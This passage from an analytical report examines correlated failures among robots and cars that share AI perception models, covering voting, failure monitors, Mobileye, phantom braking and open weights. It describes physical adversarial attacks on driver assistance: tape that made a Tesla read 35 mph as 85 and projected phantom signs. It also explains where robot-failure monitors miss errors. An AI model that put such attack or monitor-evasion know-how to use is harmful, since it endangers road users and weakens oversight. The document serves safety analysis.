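The effect can be very large. Suppose half of all possible models would fail in 1% of situations, such as those with glass on a patterned tray, and only one in 1,000 would fail in each of the rest. Then

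E[θ] = 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0060

E[θ²] = 0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.001² ≈ 0.0025

Each model fails in about 1 in 167 situations. If their failures were independent, both would fail in 1 in 28,000 situations, but they actually fail together in 1 in 400, about 70 times as often. Two robots that ran the same model and behaved identically would fail together in 1 in 167. Replacing one of two identical models with a separately built one therefore makes joint failures 2.4 times rarer, whereas they would be 167 times rarer if failures were independent.

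Differences in difficulty also seemed to explain most of the excess joint failures in the Embodied Agent Arena. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) found a similar excess in software written by AI, with 429 coincident failures among 48 programs where independence predicted about 115.

Adding more models has diminishing returns for the same reason. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, five programs that vote on each answer would fail less than once in a billion cases if they failed independently. When some cases are harder than others, seventeen programs are needed to reach that failure rate.

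The formula gives an average over all possible pairs of models. Two particular models may do better, and might even fail in entirely different situations. We also can't calculate the result for real robots, because measuring θ would require many independently developed versions, as Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity*. The models of A and B were not developed independently, since they descend from one checkpoint. In the numerical example, they would probably fail together at a rate between 1 in 400 and 1 in 167.

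### Models with opposite weaknesses

Developers can try to do better than this by making their models differ on purpose. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to versions built with different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, so a situation can be hard for A's model and easy for B's:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

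The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to produce models that fail in the same situations. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, in which case the models fail together less often than independent models would.

Suppose A's model fails half the time with glass and B's fails half the time in dim light. Glass and dim light each occur in 1% of situations, never together, and both models otherwise fail once in 1,000. Each model still fails in 1 in 167 situations overall, but both fail in only 1 in 91,000, about a third of the rate if their failures were independent.

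Using different sensors may not stop robots from failing together. An infrared depth camera can work in the dark and an ordinary camera can't, but glass is hard for both, as Han and colleagues found with their cup-hanging robot. In a kitchen full of glasses, the two cameras' errors could easily have a positive covariance.

Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. They mention calculations from two sets of experimental data, one showing a positive correlation and the other a negative one, but they call the negative case rather contrived. They do expect deliberate differences to help on average, as long as the versions are equally reliable. For example, if a hotel has five robots, needs only one to work, and can choose among three equally good models, it would do better on average to split the robots two, two and one than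 three, one and one.

However, if B's model is different from A's but much worse, it may fail so often that it also fails in many of the situations that are hard for A's model. Two models built separately with A's method could then be safer than the mixed pair.

### When is one bad day worse than many small ones?

A thousand accidents on one day do more harm than a thousand spread over three years if they exhaust something people need afterwards, such as emergency care. Suppose the emergency services could handle 300 robot accidents a day. A shock to the single-model fleet would leave 700 people waiting, while the smaller shocks to the four-model fleet would leave nobody waiting.

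If the services could handle only 100 accidents a day, the advantage of four models would be less clear. Over 27 years, the single model would leave 900 people waiting on one day. The four models would leave 150 people waiting on each of four days, or 600 in total. Fewer people would wait, but the services would be overloaded four times as often.

The worst case depends on where accidents happen as well as when. A thousand accidents spread evenly among 500 hospitals would mean two for each, which most could probably manage. The same number in one city could be more than its hospitals could treat. Accidents might be widely spread if new packaging triggered the defect, but concentrated if a local storm did.

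Insurers face a similar problem, called accumulation, when one event leads to claims on many policies at once. If every harmful error in the example costs $100,000, an ordinary year brings about 365 claims, worth $36.5 million. With independent errors, hardly any year would have more than 450 claims. With one shared model, each year has a 3.6% chance of a shock that adds about $100 million in a single day. With four models, the chance rises to 14%, but the added cost falls to $25 million.

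The average cost is the same in all three cases, so an insurer that looked only at averages would charge the same premium, even though it would need very different reserves. Selling more policies doesn't solve this, because doubling the number of robots also doubles the size of the shock, while ordinary variation grows by a factor of only about 1.4. An insurer that covers both A and B may think it has spread its risk between two companies when a single checkpoint could produce claims from both. To avoid this mistake, it would have to ask which checkpoint each maker's robots descend from.

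Withdrawing a model can also cause disruption, even if the defect has hurt nobody. Suppose a supplier finds a dangerous error and every robot with its model must stop until the error is fixed. In the single-model fleet, all 100,000 robots stop. A hospital that relies on them to deliver meals would have to find staff to deliver every meal that day. If the hospital's robots were divided equally among four models, three-quarters would keep working, though it might face four times as many withdrawals over the years.

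Having many accidents at once makes little difference when they don't require the same scarce resources. A broken hand is no worse because other people broke theirs on the same day, and a thousand households can each sweep up one broken glass. Concentrated failures may even be easier to correct. In a fleet that averages one accident a day, ten in one day would be strong evidence of a common cause. If a defect instead added one accident every ten days, the extra accidents could pass for bad luck for a long time, and the defect would stay in every robot.

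### How much harm could the robots do?

The fleet example counts errors regardless of severity, and most errors by current robots would probably do little damage. If 1 in 100 harmful errors caused a serious injury, the day with 1,000 failures would seriously injure about ten people. That would be a major accident, but very far from a society-wide catastrophe.

Physical limits keep most of the harm close to the robot. If the centre of mass of the 40-kilogram Agile ONE SN is about 0.7 metres above the floor, a fall releases at most 40 × 9.8 × 0.7, or roughly 275 joules. A 1,500-kilogram car at 50 km/h carries about 145,000 joules, some 500 times as much. A falling humanoid could still badly hurt a child or a frail patient, and a small robot holding a knife or a pan of hot oil doesn't need much energy to injure someone. But it can normally reach only the few people around it. As a rough upper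 limit,

people injured in one day ≤ robots that fail × people within reach of each

The number of robots also keeps today's worst case low, since there is no evidence that 100,000 humanoids run one supplier's model. An attack could exceed the 1% in the example because an attacker doesn't have to wait for a rare condition, but it could affect only robots that run vulnerable models.

The number of people within a robot's reach is a less secure limit on harm, because it depends on the robot's task. A robot that leaves a cloth on a hot stove could start a fire in a block of flats, and one that puts the wrong medicine on a trolley could harm a patient two floors away. As makers give robots such tasks, the harm from one failure could grow even if the robots become no stronger or more numerous.

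## What happened when many carmakers bought perception from one supplier?

Carmakers began sharing a supplier of machine vision long before robot makers did. Mobileye, an Israeli company majority-owned by Intel, sells camera systems that detect vehicles, pedestrians, lanes and road signs, and more than 50 carmakers work with it. Drivers of many brands have reported similar errors, especially sudden braking for no visible reason. But the published complaints don't identify who supplied the system in each car, so we can't tell from them whether the errors depend on the supplier or the carmaker. Experiments with fake and altered signs give somewhat better evidence. One weakness found in a Mobileye camera seems to have disappeared in a later version, and a trick that exploited a different weakness fooled both Mobileye's system and Tesla's.

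### The size of Mobileye's share

More than 230 million vehicles contain Mobileye's chips, according to the company's *Form 10-K* for 2025, its annual report to US investors. Mobileye shipped 35.7 million systems that year, 23% more than in 2024. Carmakers build roughly 90 million vehicles a year worldwide, so at one system per vehicle these shipments would equip about 40% of them. This estimate is rough because some systems may have gone into inventory. Mobileye's share of vehicles with driver assistance should be higher.

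Mobileye's ten largest customers had all placed follow-on orders for basic driver assistance by the end of 2025, according to the company. Mobileye (2026) also announced a new high-volume programme with Stellantis in its second-quarter results. But Tesla switched to its own system in 2017, and in 2024 Zeekr decided to use its own for much of the production of one model.

Mobileye relies on a single manufacturer, STMicroelectronics, for its EyeQ chips. During the semiconductor shortage of 2021 and 2022, STMicroelectronics could not make enough of them, and Mobileye's inventory shrank. A shortage like this can delay cars from several brands at once.

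### What carmakers add to the shared part

A basic Mobileye system is an EyeQ chip behind the windscreen that runs software to interpret images from a front camera. It can warn of a collision, detect when the car is leaving its lane and read speed limits. Most carmakers get it through an integrator such as Valeo, ZF or Magna, which builds it into the vehicle.

Since the fifth generation of the chip, carmakers have been able to write part of the driving software themselves. They can decide how the car responds to traffic signals or when it gives way, and vary this by region, road type or weather. The sensing, perception and core rules for safe driving stay the same. Two brands can therefore feel different to drive and still misread the same sign, much as two robot makers can train different action heads on the same frozen backbone.

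Differences in the braking logic can hide a shared error. Emergency braking depends partly on the time to collision:

time to collision = distance to the object / closing speed

Suppose cars from two brands use the same chip, and while they are travelling at 120 km/h (33 metres per second), it mistakes a shadow for a stationary car 50 metres ahead. The estimated time to collision is 1.5 seconds. Brand P's car is set to brake fully whenever the camera's estimate falls below 1.6 seconds, so it stops on the motorway, while brand Q's car waits for radar to confirm the obstacle and drives on. Only P's drivers complain, so P appears to be the cause, although both cars made the same perception error.

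Other errors affect only one car. Brussels Signal's *Another state launches probe into driver-assisted systems after reports of ‘phantom breaking’* (2026) explains that the camera can make errors if the windscreen is dirty, or if a workshop replaces the windscreen without recalibrating the system.

Some brands also share a map. Mobileye estimates that over 8 million vehicles send it road data, which it combines into a detailed map and sends back to cars. The map can help correct camera errors. For example, a car can check the speed limit its camera reads against the usual limit for that road. But a wrong map entry could cause errors in cars of several brands on the same stretch of road on the same day.

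### Phantom braking in France, Belgium and the United States

In phantom braking, a car brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there. The French cases drew wide attention after April 2025, when a woman's 2020 Peugeot 208 braked suddenly on the A40 motorway and another vehicle hit it from behind. By mid-2025, according to Brussels Signal, more than 300 drivers of various car brands had described similar events in detail. A parliamentary question in the Assemblée nationale listed shadows on the road, disturbed radar and poorly detected signs as possible triggers.

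The number of complaints doesn't show that the systems have become worse. Automatic emergency braking became mandatory in all new EU cars in July 2024, so more cars can now brake by themselves. Publicity also encourages people to report incidents they might once have kept to themselves.

France's vehicle regulator is investigating phantom braking. The Ministère de la Transition écologique's online form, *Signalements freinages intempestifs*, asks drivers for the make and model of their car. The ministry is considering software defects, badly calibrated sensors and faulty integration as causes, according to The Connexion's *Drivers in France bring legal case over ‘phantom braking’*. The cause matters for the comparison with robots because a software defect could come from a supplier and affect several brands, whereas bad calibration may be the fault of one workshop.

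Drivers have also gone to court. Caradisiac's *Freinage fantôme* (2026) reported a group action in Aix-en-Provence in June, and The Connexion describes a complaint by eleven drivers, whose lawyer wants to know whether suppliers share responsibility. In September, Breizh-Info's *Freinages fantômes* (2026) reported that a drivers' association was still criticising the government's slow response.

The individual stories are hard to interpret. A Ford Focus stopped suddenly on a motorway and veered towards the barrier. A Dacia Sandero stopped after a roundabout and would not restart. A Skoda Kodiaq and a Cupra Formentor each tightened the seat belts and stopped completely on a motorway. Skoda and Cupra belong to Volkswagen, so the resemblance could come from the group's own emergency functions as easily as from a shared camera. The Cupra's owner said the car had stored no fault record, so even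 an engineer with access to it might not have found the cause.

Belgium's road-safety institute is investigating related problems, including misread speed limits. Some cars apply a 30 or 50 km/h sign on a parallel road to the motorway, or obey a 70 km/h sign meant only for traffic taking the exit. Others react to the small speed-limit signs on the backs of lorries. In these cases the camera may read the number correctly, but the system misjudges which vehicles the sign applies to. Any supplier's system could make the same mistake, just as robots with unrelated models have trouble with glass.

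A carmaker's cars can brake unexpectedly even if it doesn't share a perception supplier with other carmakers. In February 2022, the US road-safety regulator opened an investigation into unexpected braking in 416,000 Tesla cars from 2021 and 2022, built years after Tesla had left Mobileye (Hawkins, *Tesla's 'phantom braking' problem is now being investigated by the US government*). By the time the regulator closed the case in June 2026, it had linked 1,182 reports to the problem (NHTSA, *Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2026).

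Early suspicions about a driver-assistance system can also be wrong, as they were after a crash in Romania killed seven people in January 2026. Investigators found that the car had not been using lane assistance and that the driver had consumed alcohol, cocaine and cannabis.

To separate the supplier's influence from the carmaker's, an investigator would need complaint rates for each combination of supplier and carmaker. Suppose carmaker P puts chip X in its small cars and chip Y in its large ones, while carmaker Q uses only chip X. If P's small cars and all of Q's cars each produce 30 complaints per 100,000 vehicles, and P's large cars produce 5, chip X is the likely cause. If both of P's ranges produce 30 and Q's cars produce 5, P's braking logic is the more likely cause. Regulators could make this comparison if carmakers told them which chip and software version each model contains.

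### Tape on a speed-limit sign

The best-known error in a Mobileye camera comes from an experiment that the security company McAfee published as *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). The researchers designed stickers that made their own webcam-based system misread road signs. They then tested stickered signs on a 2016 Tesla Model S and Model X, both with Mobileye's EyeQ3 chip, and the cars misread a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. The camera still read 85 when the researchers had removed all but a strip of black tape, about two inches long, that lengthened the middle bar of the 3.

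When the tester double-tapped the lever for cruise control, the car took the misread limit as its target speed and began to accelerate. The tester braked well before the car reached 85 mph.

McAfee also tested a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera, which did not appear to make the mistake, but the tests were very limited. Mobileye said its newer versions dealt with the problem. Neither Mobileye nor Tesla had announced plans to correct the older system, so the weakness remained in cars already on the road. Tesla's newest models at the time no longer used Mobileye and did not appear to read speed-limit signs.

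Mobileye's cameras were then in more than 40 million vehicles, but both EyeQ3 cars in the experiment were Teslas. Other brands' cars with the same chip and software may well have misread the sign too. They would have sped up only if the carmaker had connected the reading to cruise control in a similar way.

*Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test* (Claims Journal, 2020) reports that Missy Cummings, an automation expert, saw a broader weakness in the systems behind self-driving cars, not one specific to Tesla or Mobileye. McAfee's stickers partly support her view, because the researchers designed them on one system and they worked almost immediately on another. Later researchers found the same kind of attack transfer among robot models.

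### Phantoms that fooled two rival systems

A second line of research used light instead of stickers. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues showed images of objects and road signs to two driver-assistance systems, the Mobileye 630 and the one in Tesla's Model X. Both treated flat images that appeared for only a moment as real. The researchers also hid a road sign in an advertisement on a digital billboard, which made the Tesla stop suddenly.

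Two generations of Tesla's computer, Hardware 2.5 and Hardware 3, were both vulnerable in tests. The Tesla and Mobileye systems had been separate since 2017, so a common supplier doesn't explain why the same trick worked on both. More likely, neither system checked well enough whether what the camera detected was a solid object. Two robot makers with unrelated models could have the same weakness if neither compared the camera image with a depth measurement.

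The harm depended on whether the system could control the car. The Mobileye 630 PRO is an add-on that warns the driver. In *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera* (2021), a traffic sign projected from a drone made it give a false notice, which a driver could ignore, while a false sign made the Tesla stop.

A later study, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), tried published attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems. Some attacks succeeded fully against certain functions, but that success did not generalise, which suggests that attacks on road signs often don't carry over from one commercial system to another. One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory once they have detected it, so an attack meant to hide the sign has to work from the moment the sign comes into view. The study doesn't show whether an attack carries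 over between brands with the same supplier, which we would need to know to compare them with robots that share a model.

### How Takata's defect spread

Takata's airbag inflators had a supplier defect that investigators could trace. The inflators contained ammonium nitrate, which can degrade after years of heat and humidity. A damaged inflator could explode when the airbag opened and throw metal fragments at the people in the car. More than 30 people died worldwide.

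Honda recalled about 4,000 cars in 2008 because of faulty Takata airbag inflators. Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and BMW began their own recalls in 2013, and other brands followed. In the United States alone, the recalls eventually covered about 67 million inflators. Because each brand recalled its own cars, a problem that started small at Honda took years to emerge as a defect in much of the industry.

Investigators could connect these accidents because a ruptured inflator is physical evidence and carries its maker's name. A wrong estimate in a perception system may leave no trace unless the car saves the camera images and the software's output. Takata's defect was harder to correct, though, because mechanics had to replace every inflator by hand, while a supplier can correct software remotely if the machines accept updates.

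Mobileye tells its investors that it could face a similar situation. It says that its products have occasionally had defects, some discovered only after customers had put them on the road, and that it may have to take part in recalls. It adds that each carmaker has its own recall practices. A perception defect could therefore reach the public as several unconnected recalls, as Takata's did.

### How far the comparison with humanoids goes

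A fault that affected 1% of the vehicles with Mobileye chips on one day would involve 2.3 million of them. Such a fault would have been hard to miss, so presumably it has never happened. This is some evidence that a widely shared perception system need not lead to disaster, but much weaker evidence against smaller shared errors, which could be scattered among the ordinary complaints about a dozen brands.

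Drivers also keep some errors out of the records. If the camera misses a stopped lorry, an attentive driver brakes anyway, and nobody reports the miss. False braking is harder for a driver to prevent, because a car at 120 km/h travels about 50 metres in the 1.5 seconds the driver may take to react. Complaints therefore reveal false braking much better than missed braking. A humanoid in a kitchen usually has no person ready to correct its movements, so failing to detect a glass is more likely to cause an accident, and also more likely to be noticed.

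Mobileye's functions are also narrow. A speed-limit sign has a small number of readings, and engineers can test all of them in many kinds of weather, but nobody can list every object a hospital robot might have to pick up. Newer Mobileye designs for self-driving cars also add a second, separate sensing system, which most robots don't have.

Robot makers can share more than carmakers do. Brands P and Q share the part that detects the obstacle, but each can have its own braking rule. Robots A and B may share both the misjudged distance to a glass and the resulting movement. However, robot makers can retrain the model's perception, while Mobileye keeps its own fixed for all its customers. After retraining, the supplier's tests of the original model don't fully apply to the finished robot.

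People keep cars for many years, so several generations of Mobileye's chip are on the road at once. This accidental variety is why the tape trick would not have worked on every car with a Mobileye camera. A humanoid can receive a new checkpoint without a new chip, so if makers update promptly, old errors should disappear sooner than they do in cars, though new ones will also spread faster.

The number of machines affects how quickly anyone would discover a shared error. Suppose an error occurs once per million machine-days. It would happen 230 times a day among 230 million vehicles in daily use, and about once every three years among 1,000 humanoids. Small fleets limit the harm, but they leave each maker with too few incidents to recognise a pattern.

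## Can different models on one robot catch each other's errors?

A second model can catch many of a robot's errors, but probably fewer than it would if the two models failed independently. Software engineers have tested a similar idea since the 1980s by letting separately written programs vote. Voting helps, but it can't remove an error that most of the programs share. Robotics researchers have built monitors that check a single control model. The best detect most failures in small tests, though they can be slow or raise false alarms, and some depend on the model they are checking.

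### Programs that vote

In N-version programming, several teams write a program to the same specification without consulting each other. The computer runs every version on each input and uses the majority's answer. If three versions each fail on one input in 100, independently, the probability that at least two fail together is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about once in 3,400 inputs.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Twenty-seven students at two US universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each program passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. Six programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But programs failed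 together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some tests eight failed at once. The students also largely agreed on which parts of the problem were hardest, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation of joint failures. Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

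Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with AI coding agents in place of students. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 set-ups, and 48 of these produced a program that passed the 200 tests. In a million further tests, 27 programs never failed and the worst failed 10,469 times. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The researchers could compare the failures of 158 pairs of programs written with different tools, and in 87 pairs both programs failed on exactly the same tests.

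Most of the failing programs made the same geometry mistake. They had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but they calculated the circle through all three points. If the points lie almost in a line, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them.

Voting still helped a great deal. Across all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, Ron and colleagues found an average of 131 failures per group, compared with 387 for a single program.

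Both findings can be true because a vote of three removes an error that only one program makes and keeps an error that two of them share. A rough calculation reproduces the result. The worst groups failed on 419 tests, so suppose the circle mistake affects those 419 tests and 18 of the 48 programs make it. Then 5,406 groups contain at least two of the 18, and the average number of failures per group is

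419 × 5,406 / 17,296 ≈ 131

By this count, voting removed almost every other error, including about 10,000 failures by the worst program, which caused more than half of all individual failures. Without that program, the rest would have averaged 173 failures each, and voting would have looked less impressive.

### How much a vote of five adds

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much of the ideal benefit a vote delivers. They had 12 language models write programs for 224 problems, in five programming languages and with three styles of prompt, and discarded programs that failed basic tests. They then calculated

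effectiveness = actual gain from voting / gain expected if failures were independent

On average, a single program solved a problem completely 88% of the time, a vote of three programs 90%, and a vote of five 91%. The effectiveness was 0.43 with three votes and 0.44 with five, but only 0.24 when all five programs came from one model. Using several programming languages helped less than using several models, and changing the prompt made almost no difference. Failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest a problem allowed, where checking one program against another would be most useful.

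No combination beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone was 98% reliable, and the best pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, was 97% reliable. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) found something similar with 15 models. Their majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but you can't tell from a vote which one to trust.

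A formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) explains why extra voters soon stop helping. It gives the variance of the share of correct votes, and from that we can work out how many independent voters a group is worth:

equivalent independent voters = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Here N is the number of voters and ρ is the average correlation between their successes. For the two best models in the Embodied Agent Arena, ρ is about 0.37, partly because some tasks were hard for every model. With that correlation, five voters are equivalent to two independent ones, and no number of voters is equivalent to more than 2.7 independent ones.

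### Monitors that watch a robot

Monitoring is easier than voting because a monitor only has to detect that something has gone wrong. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, a system that combines two detectors. The first compares the control model's successive plans. Many robot models plan several movements ahead and make a new plan before finishing the old one, so the plans overlap. Frequent differences where they overlap suggest that the robot is behaving erratically. The second detector sends video from the robot's camera to a general vision-language model, such as GPT-4o, to assess whether the robot is making progress.

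In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on signals inside the VLA, recorded during successful and failed attempts, so that it learned which patterns go with failure. They compared it with an outside monitor, Qwen3-VL, which watched the camera images.

*Spotter* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also tries to repair the error. A Qwen model screens each batch of movements while the robot keeps working. If it flags a possible problem, a judge model (either Qwen or GPT-6 Astra) examines the images, the robot's readings and the history of the attempt. The judge can then take over, for instance to move the arm back and shift the gripper sideways, before returning control.

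The table shows how these monitors performed. The Sentinel figures come from a real robot pushing a chair, with ten successful and ten failed attempts. The next two rows come from OpenVLA in simulation, and the Spotter figures come from simulated kitchen tasks. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures a monitor catches and the share of successes it doesn't flag, so guessing gives 50%.

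| Monitor | What it shares with the control model | Detection | False alarms | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel, comparing plans | The whole model | 8 of 10 failures | 1 in 10 successes | Alarm 9.8 s into the attempt |
| Sentinel, GPT-4o | Camera images | 9 of 10 failures | None in 10 successes | Alarm 12.9 s into the attempt |
| Sentinel, both together | As above | 10 of 10 failures | 1 in 10 successes | Alarm 9.6 s into the attempt |
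| Hide-and-Seek | Encoder and backbone | Balanced accuracy 84% | Threshold allows 15–25% of successes | 0.001 s per check |
| Outside Qwen3-VL | Camera images; encoder of the same family | Balanced accuracy 71% | – | 2.3 s per check |
| Spotter | Camera images and robot readings; with Qwen, possibly a related encoder | – | About 15% of its interventions | A limited number of batches behind |

For Spotter, a false alarm is an intervention by the judge in an attempt the robot would have completed alone. The other 85% of interventions were in attempts that would have failed, but this figure doesn't measure what share of all failures Spotter caught.

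### Does it matter if the monitor is related?

Comparing a model's plans can't reveal an error that is the same in every plan. If A's robot locates the glass a few centimetres too far away in every image, its plans agree and Sentinel's first detector gives no alarm. In simulated tests dominated by such errors, that detector caught only 44% of failures. With an outside vision-language model added, Sentinel caught 93%, but false alarms rose by 7 percentage points. However, Agia tested control models trained for single tasks, not VLAs.

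Park and colleagues' results don't show that sharing is harmless, even though the monitor that shared the VLA's encoder and backbone beat the outside one, Qwen3-VL. The shared monitor had learned from recorded failures, and Qwen3-VL had not. The rule for Qwen3-VL was also strict, because a single image judged as a failure counted against the whole attempt. A detector that reads later parts of the model can't recover a detail that the encoder has lost, so it may have little evidence of a mistake until the robot has already made it.

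Outside monitors may also be less independent than they look. Qwen3-VL's encoder started from SigLIP 2, and OpenVLA uses SigLIP. GR00T N1.7's backbone is derived from Qwen3-VL, so a maker that used Qwen3-VL to monitor N1.7 would be pairing two closely related models. GPT-6 Astra has no publicly known link to these models. It did somewhat better than Qwen as Spotter's judge, but it is also a stronger model, so its independence may not be the reason.

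Detecting an error helps only if something can then correct it. Li and colleagues gave π0.5 a perfect detector that moved the arm back after every failed grasp and let the model try again. Its success rate in simulation barely changed, from 62.5% to 63.1%, because the model usually failed again. When Astra made the repairs, with one worked example to learn from, success rose to 71.8%, compared with 64.3% for π0.5 alone with the same number of steps. A single repair still corrected only about 10% to 20% of the errors in simulation. On a real robot, Spotter raised the number of successes in 30 attempts from 16 to 25.

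Some damage happens too quickly for a second model to prevent. A glass that falls from a 90-centimetre counter hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds, while GPT-4o took an average of 14 seconds to answer Sentinel's questions. Li and colleagues accept that Spotter can't undo irreversible damage.

### Why movements are harder to vote on than labels

Suppose a glass stands between a robot's hand and the sink. One model plans to pass 10 cm to the left of it and another plans to pass 10 cm to the right. Both paths are safe, but their average goes through the glass.

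Even deciding whether two models agree is difficult. Unlike matching labels, two good movements will almost never be described by identical numbers, so the voter needs a tolerance. Knight and Leveson gave all their students a function that treated nearly equal numbers as equal. In the 2026 replication, this function itself caused some failures, because two ways of comparing an angle that are equivalent in exact arithmetic gave different answers near the limit.

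A system can avoid the averaging problem by choosing one path. *VOTE* (2025) compares a model's latest movement with its own recent predictions for the same moment, and averages only the larger group of similar ones. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) had one fine-tuned π0 model generate several movement sequences and simulated the result of each. A separate vision-language model picked the one that best matched the robot's written plan. In both systems all the candidates come from one model, so if that model misjudges where the glass is, every candidate may miss it.

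Choosing well is also hardest after a failed grasp, when it matters most. Li and colleagues tested several ways of ranking possible next movements, and these performed close to chance at that point. Given only images from that moment, Astra ranked a successful movement above an unsuccessful one 53% of the time.

There seems to be no published test in which VLAs of different lineages vote on one robot's movements. If three models voted at every step, the majority might switch from the left path to the right one halfway, with the hand already beside the glass. If they voted only once and the robot followed the winning model, the other two could not correct later errors.

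With only two models, a disagreement shows that at least one is wrong, but not which. Engineers have successfully used pairs of programs where a safe fallback exists. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, in which two programs control the wing flaps and slats. If the programs disagree by too much, the system disconnects, and backup procedures still allow a safe landing. In a Swedish railway system, disagreement between two programs turned the signals red.

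A robot doesn't always have a safe way to stop. If it freezes while tilting a pan of hot oil, the oil keeps pouring. A humanoid that cuts its motors mid-step will fall. Stopped robots can also block a corridor, as Waymo's cars blocked traffic during the San Francisco power cut.

Frequent false alarms make this worse. Suppose a robot does 100 tasks a day and fails at one. A monitor that catches every failure but also stops one successful attempt in ten would cause about ten needless stops for each useful one. Staff might soon ignore it.

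### Do Mobileye's two systems multiply reliability?

Mobileye makes the best-known commercial claim for this kind of redundancy. Its *True Redundancy* describes a self-driving car with two sensing systems, one that uses only cameras and one that uses radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Mobileye built a separate development car to drive on each system alone, and later combined both systems in a single vehicle. It calls the systems independent backups for each other and expects the combination to go much longer between failures. According to Mobileye's *AV Safety Demands True Redundancy*, the company can test each system separately with tens of thousands of hours of data instead of millions.

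Suppose each system dangerously misses an obstacle once in 10,000 hours. If they fail independently, both fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours (10,000 × 10,000). If 1% of each system's failures have a shared cause, both fail about once in a million hours, 100 times as often.

Tests of the length Mobileye describes could not tell these cases apart. In 50,000 hours, the expected number of joint failures is 0.0005 if the systems are independent and 0.05 if they are not, so the test would almost certainly find none either way. The saving in test data therefore depends on an assumption that the shorter tests can't check. Butler and Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion about separately written programs in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that experiments can't establish independence at very high levels of reliability,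 and that subjective arguments for it are too weak.

Mobileye has a stronger case for independent errors than two teams of programmers do, because darkness affects a camera but not radar. Separate sensors very likely make joint failures rarer, but how much rarer is uncertain. The two systems could still share a map or a wrong definition of an obstacle.

Adding a system can also increase false alarms. If a car brakes whenever either system detects an obstacle, it will miss fewer real obstacles but brake for more imaginary ones. Two systems that each detect an imaginary obstacle once in 1,000 hours would together cause almost two false stops in that time.

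### What should a robot maker vary first?

No robot experiment seems to have varied the sensors, model lineage and training data separately and counted how often the models failed together, so which to change first is a judgement. A maker with money for only one change should probably start with the sensor, and choose one that measures something the control model has to estimate. The check can then be simple arithmetic instead of another learned model, as in Wang and colleagues' check of the camera image against the joint sensors.

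But the sensor has to suit the error. Finger sensors could detect that A's robot had missed the glass. B's robot needs a warning before it touches the glass, and an infrared depth camera may not give one because its light passes through glass.

The next consideration is the monitor's lineage, which matters for errors that no simple sensor can reveal, such as mistaking cleaning fluid for water. The software experiments suggest that a model from another developer is a much more useful monitor than a second copy of the same model. The maker should check which model the monitor's vision encoder was derived from, as well as the monitor's brand. It should also find out whether a better control model would prevent more errors than a monitor would catch.

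Using models from different lineages helps less if both learned from the same incomplete data. Suppose each model has a 10% chance of getting a particular scene wrong. By Cohen and colleagues' reasoning, two models trained on independent samples both get it wrong 1% of the time. If they share one sample and the error comes from a gap in it, the chance that both are wrong can stay close to 10%, however often the developer retrains them on that sample.

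A maker that already knows what its training data lacks should collect that data before adding a second model, because new data can prevent the error instead of catching it afterwards. Both π0.5 and GR00T N1.6 collided with a person less often after training on recordings that included people. For example, a maker whose recordings show only empty kitchens should record people in kitchens before paying for a second model.

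## Do open weights raise or lower the shared risk?

Open weights can raise or lower the shared risk, depending mostly on what makers would have used instead. They raise it if makers who would have built their own models adopt the same free checkpoint, and lower it if makers would otherwise all have licensed the same closed model. Open release also makes it easier for outsiders to find a defect in a model, but nobody can make every maker using a derived model apply the fix.

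### How π0.5 became Ash

Physical Intelligence publishes the weights of π0.5. Multiverse Computing, a Spanish company that compresses AI models, used them to make Ash-Droid and Ash-Libero, which it released on 4 December 2026. According to the company's announcement, quoted in らぼまる's *Multiverse Computing、Ash公開 エッジPC動作、推論高速化* (2026), the Ash models run in 40–50% less time than the original and use half the memory. Their smaller size lets models derived from π0.5 spread to robots with cheaper computers.

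There is at least one more model in between. According to Barlark's *Ash Fits on the Robot. The Benchmark Lead Is Mostly Homework* (2026), an article written by an AI model, Multiverse trained a full-size π0.5 further on simulated data and used it as the teacher for Ash-Droid, which is 42% of the size. A robot maker that fine-tunes Ash-Droid adds another generation:

π0.5 → π0.5 trained further → Ash-Droid → the maker's own version

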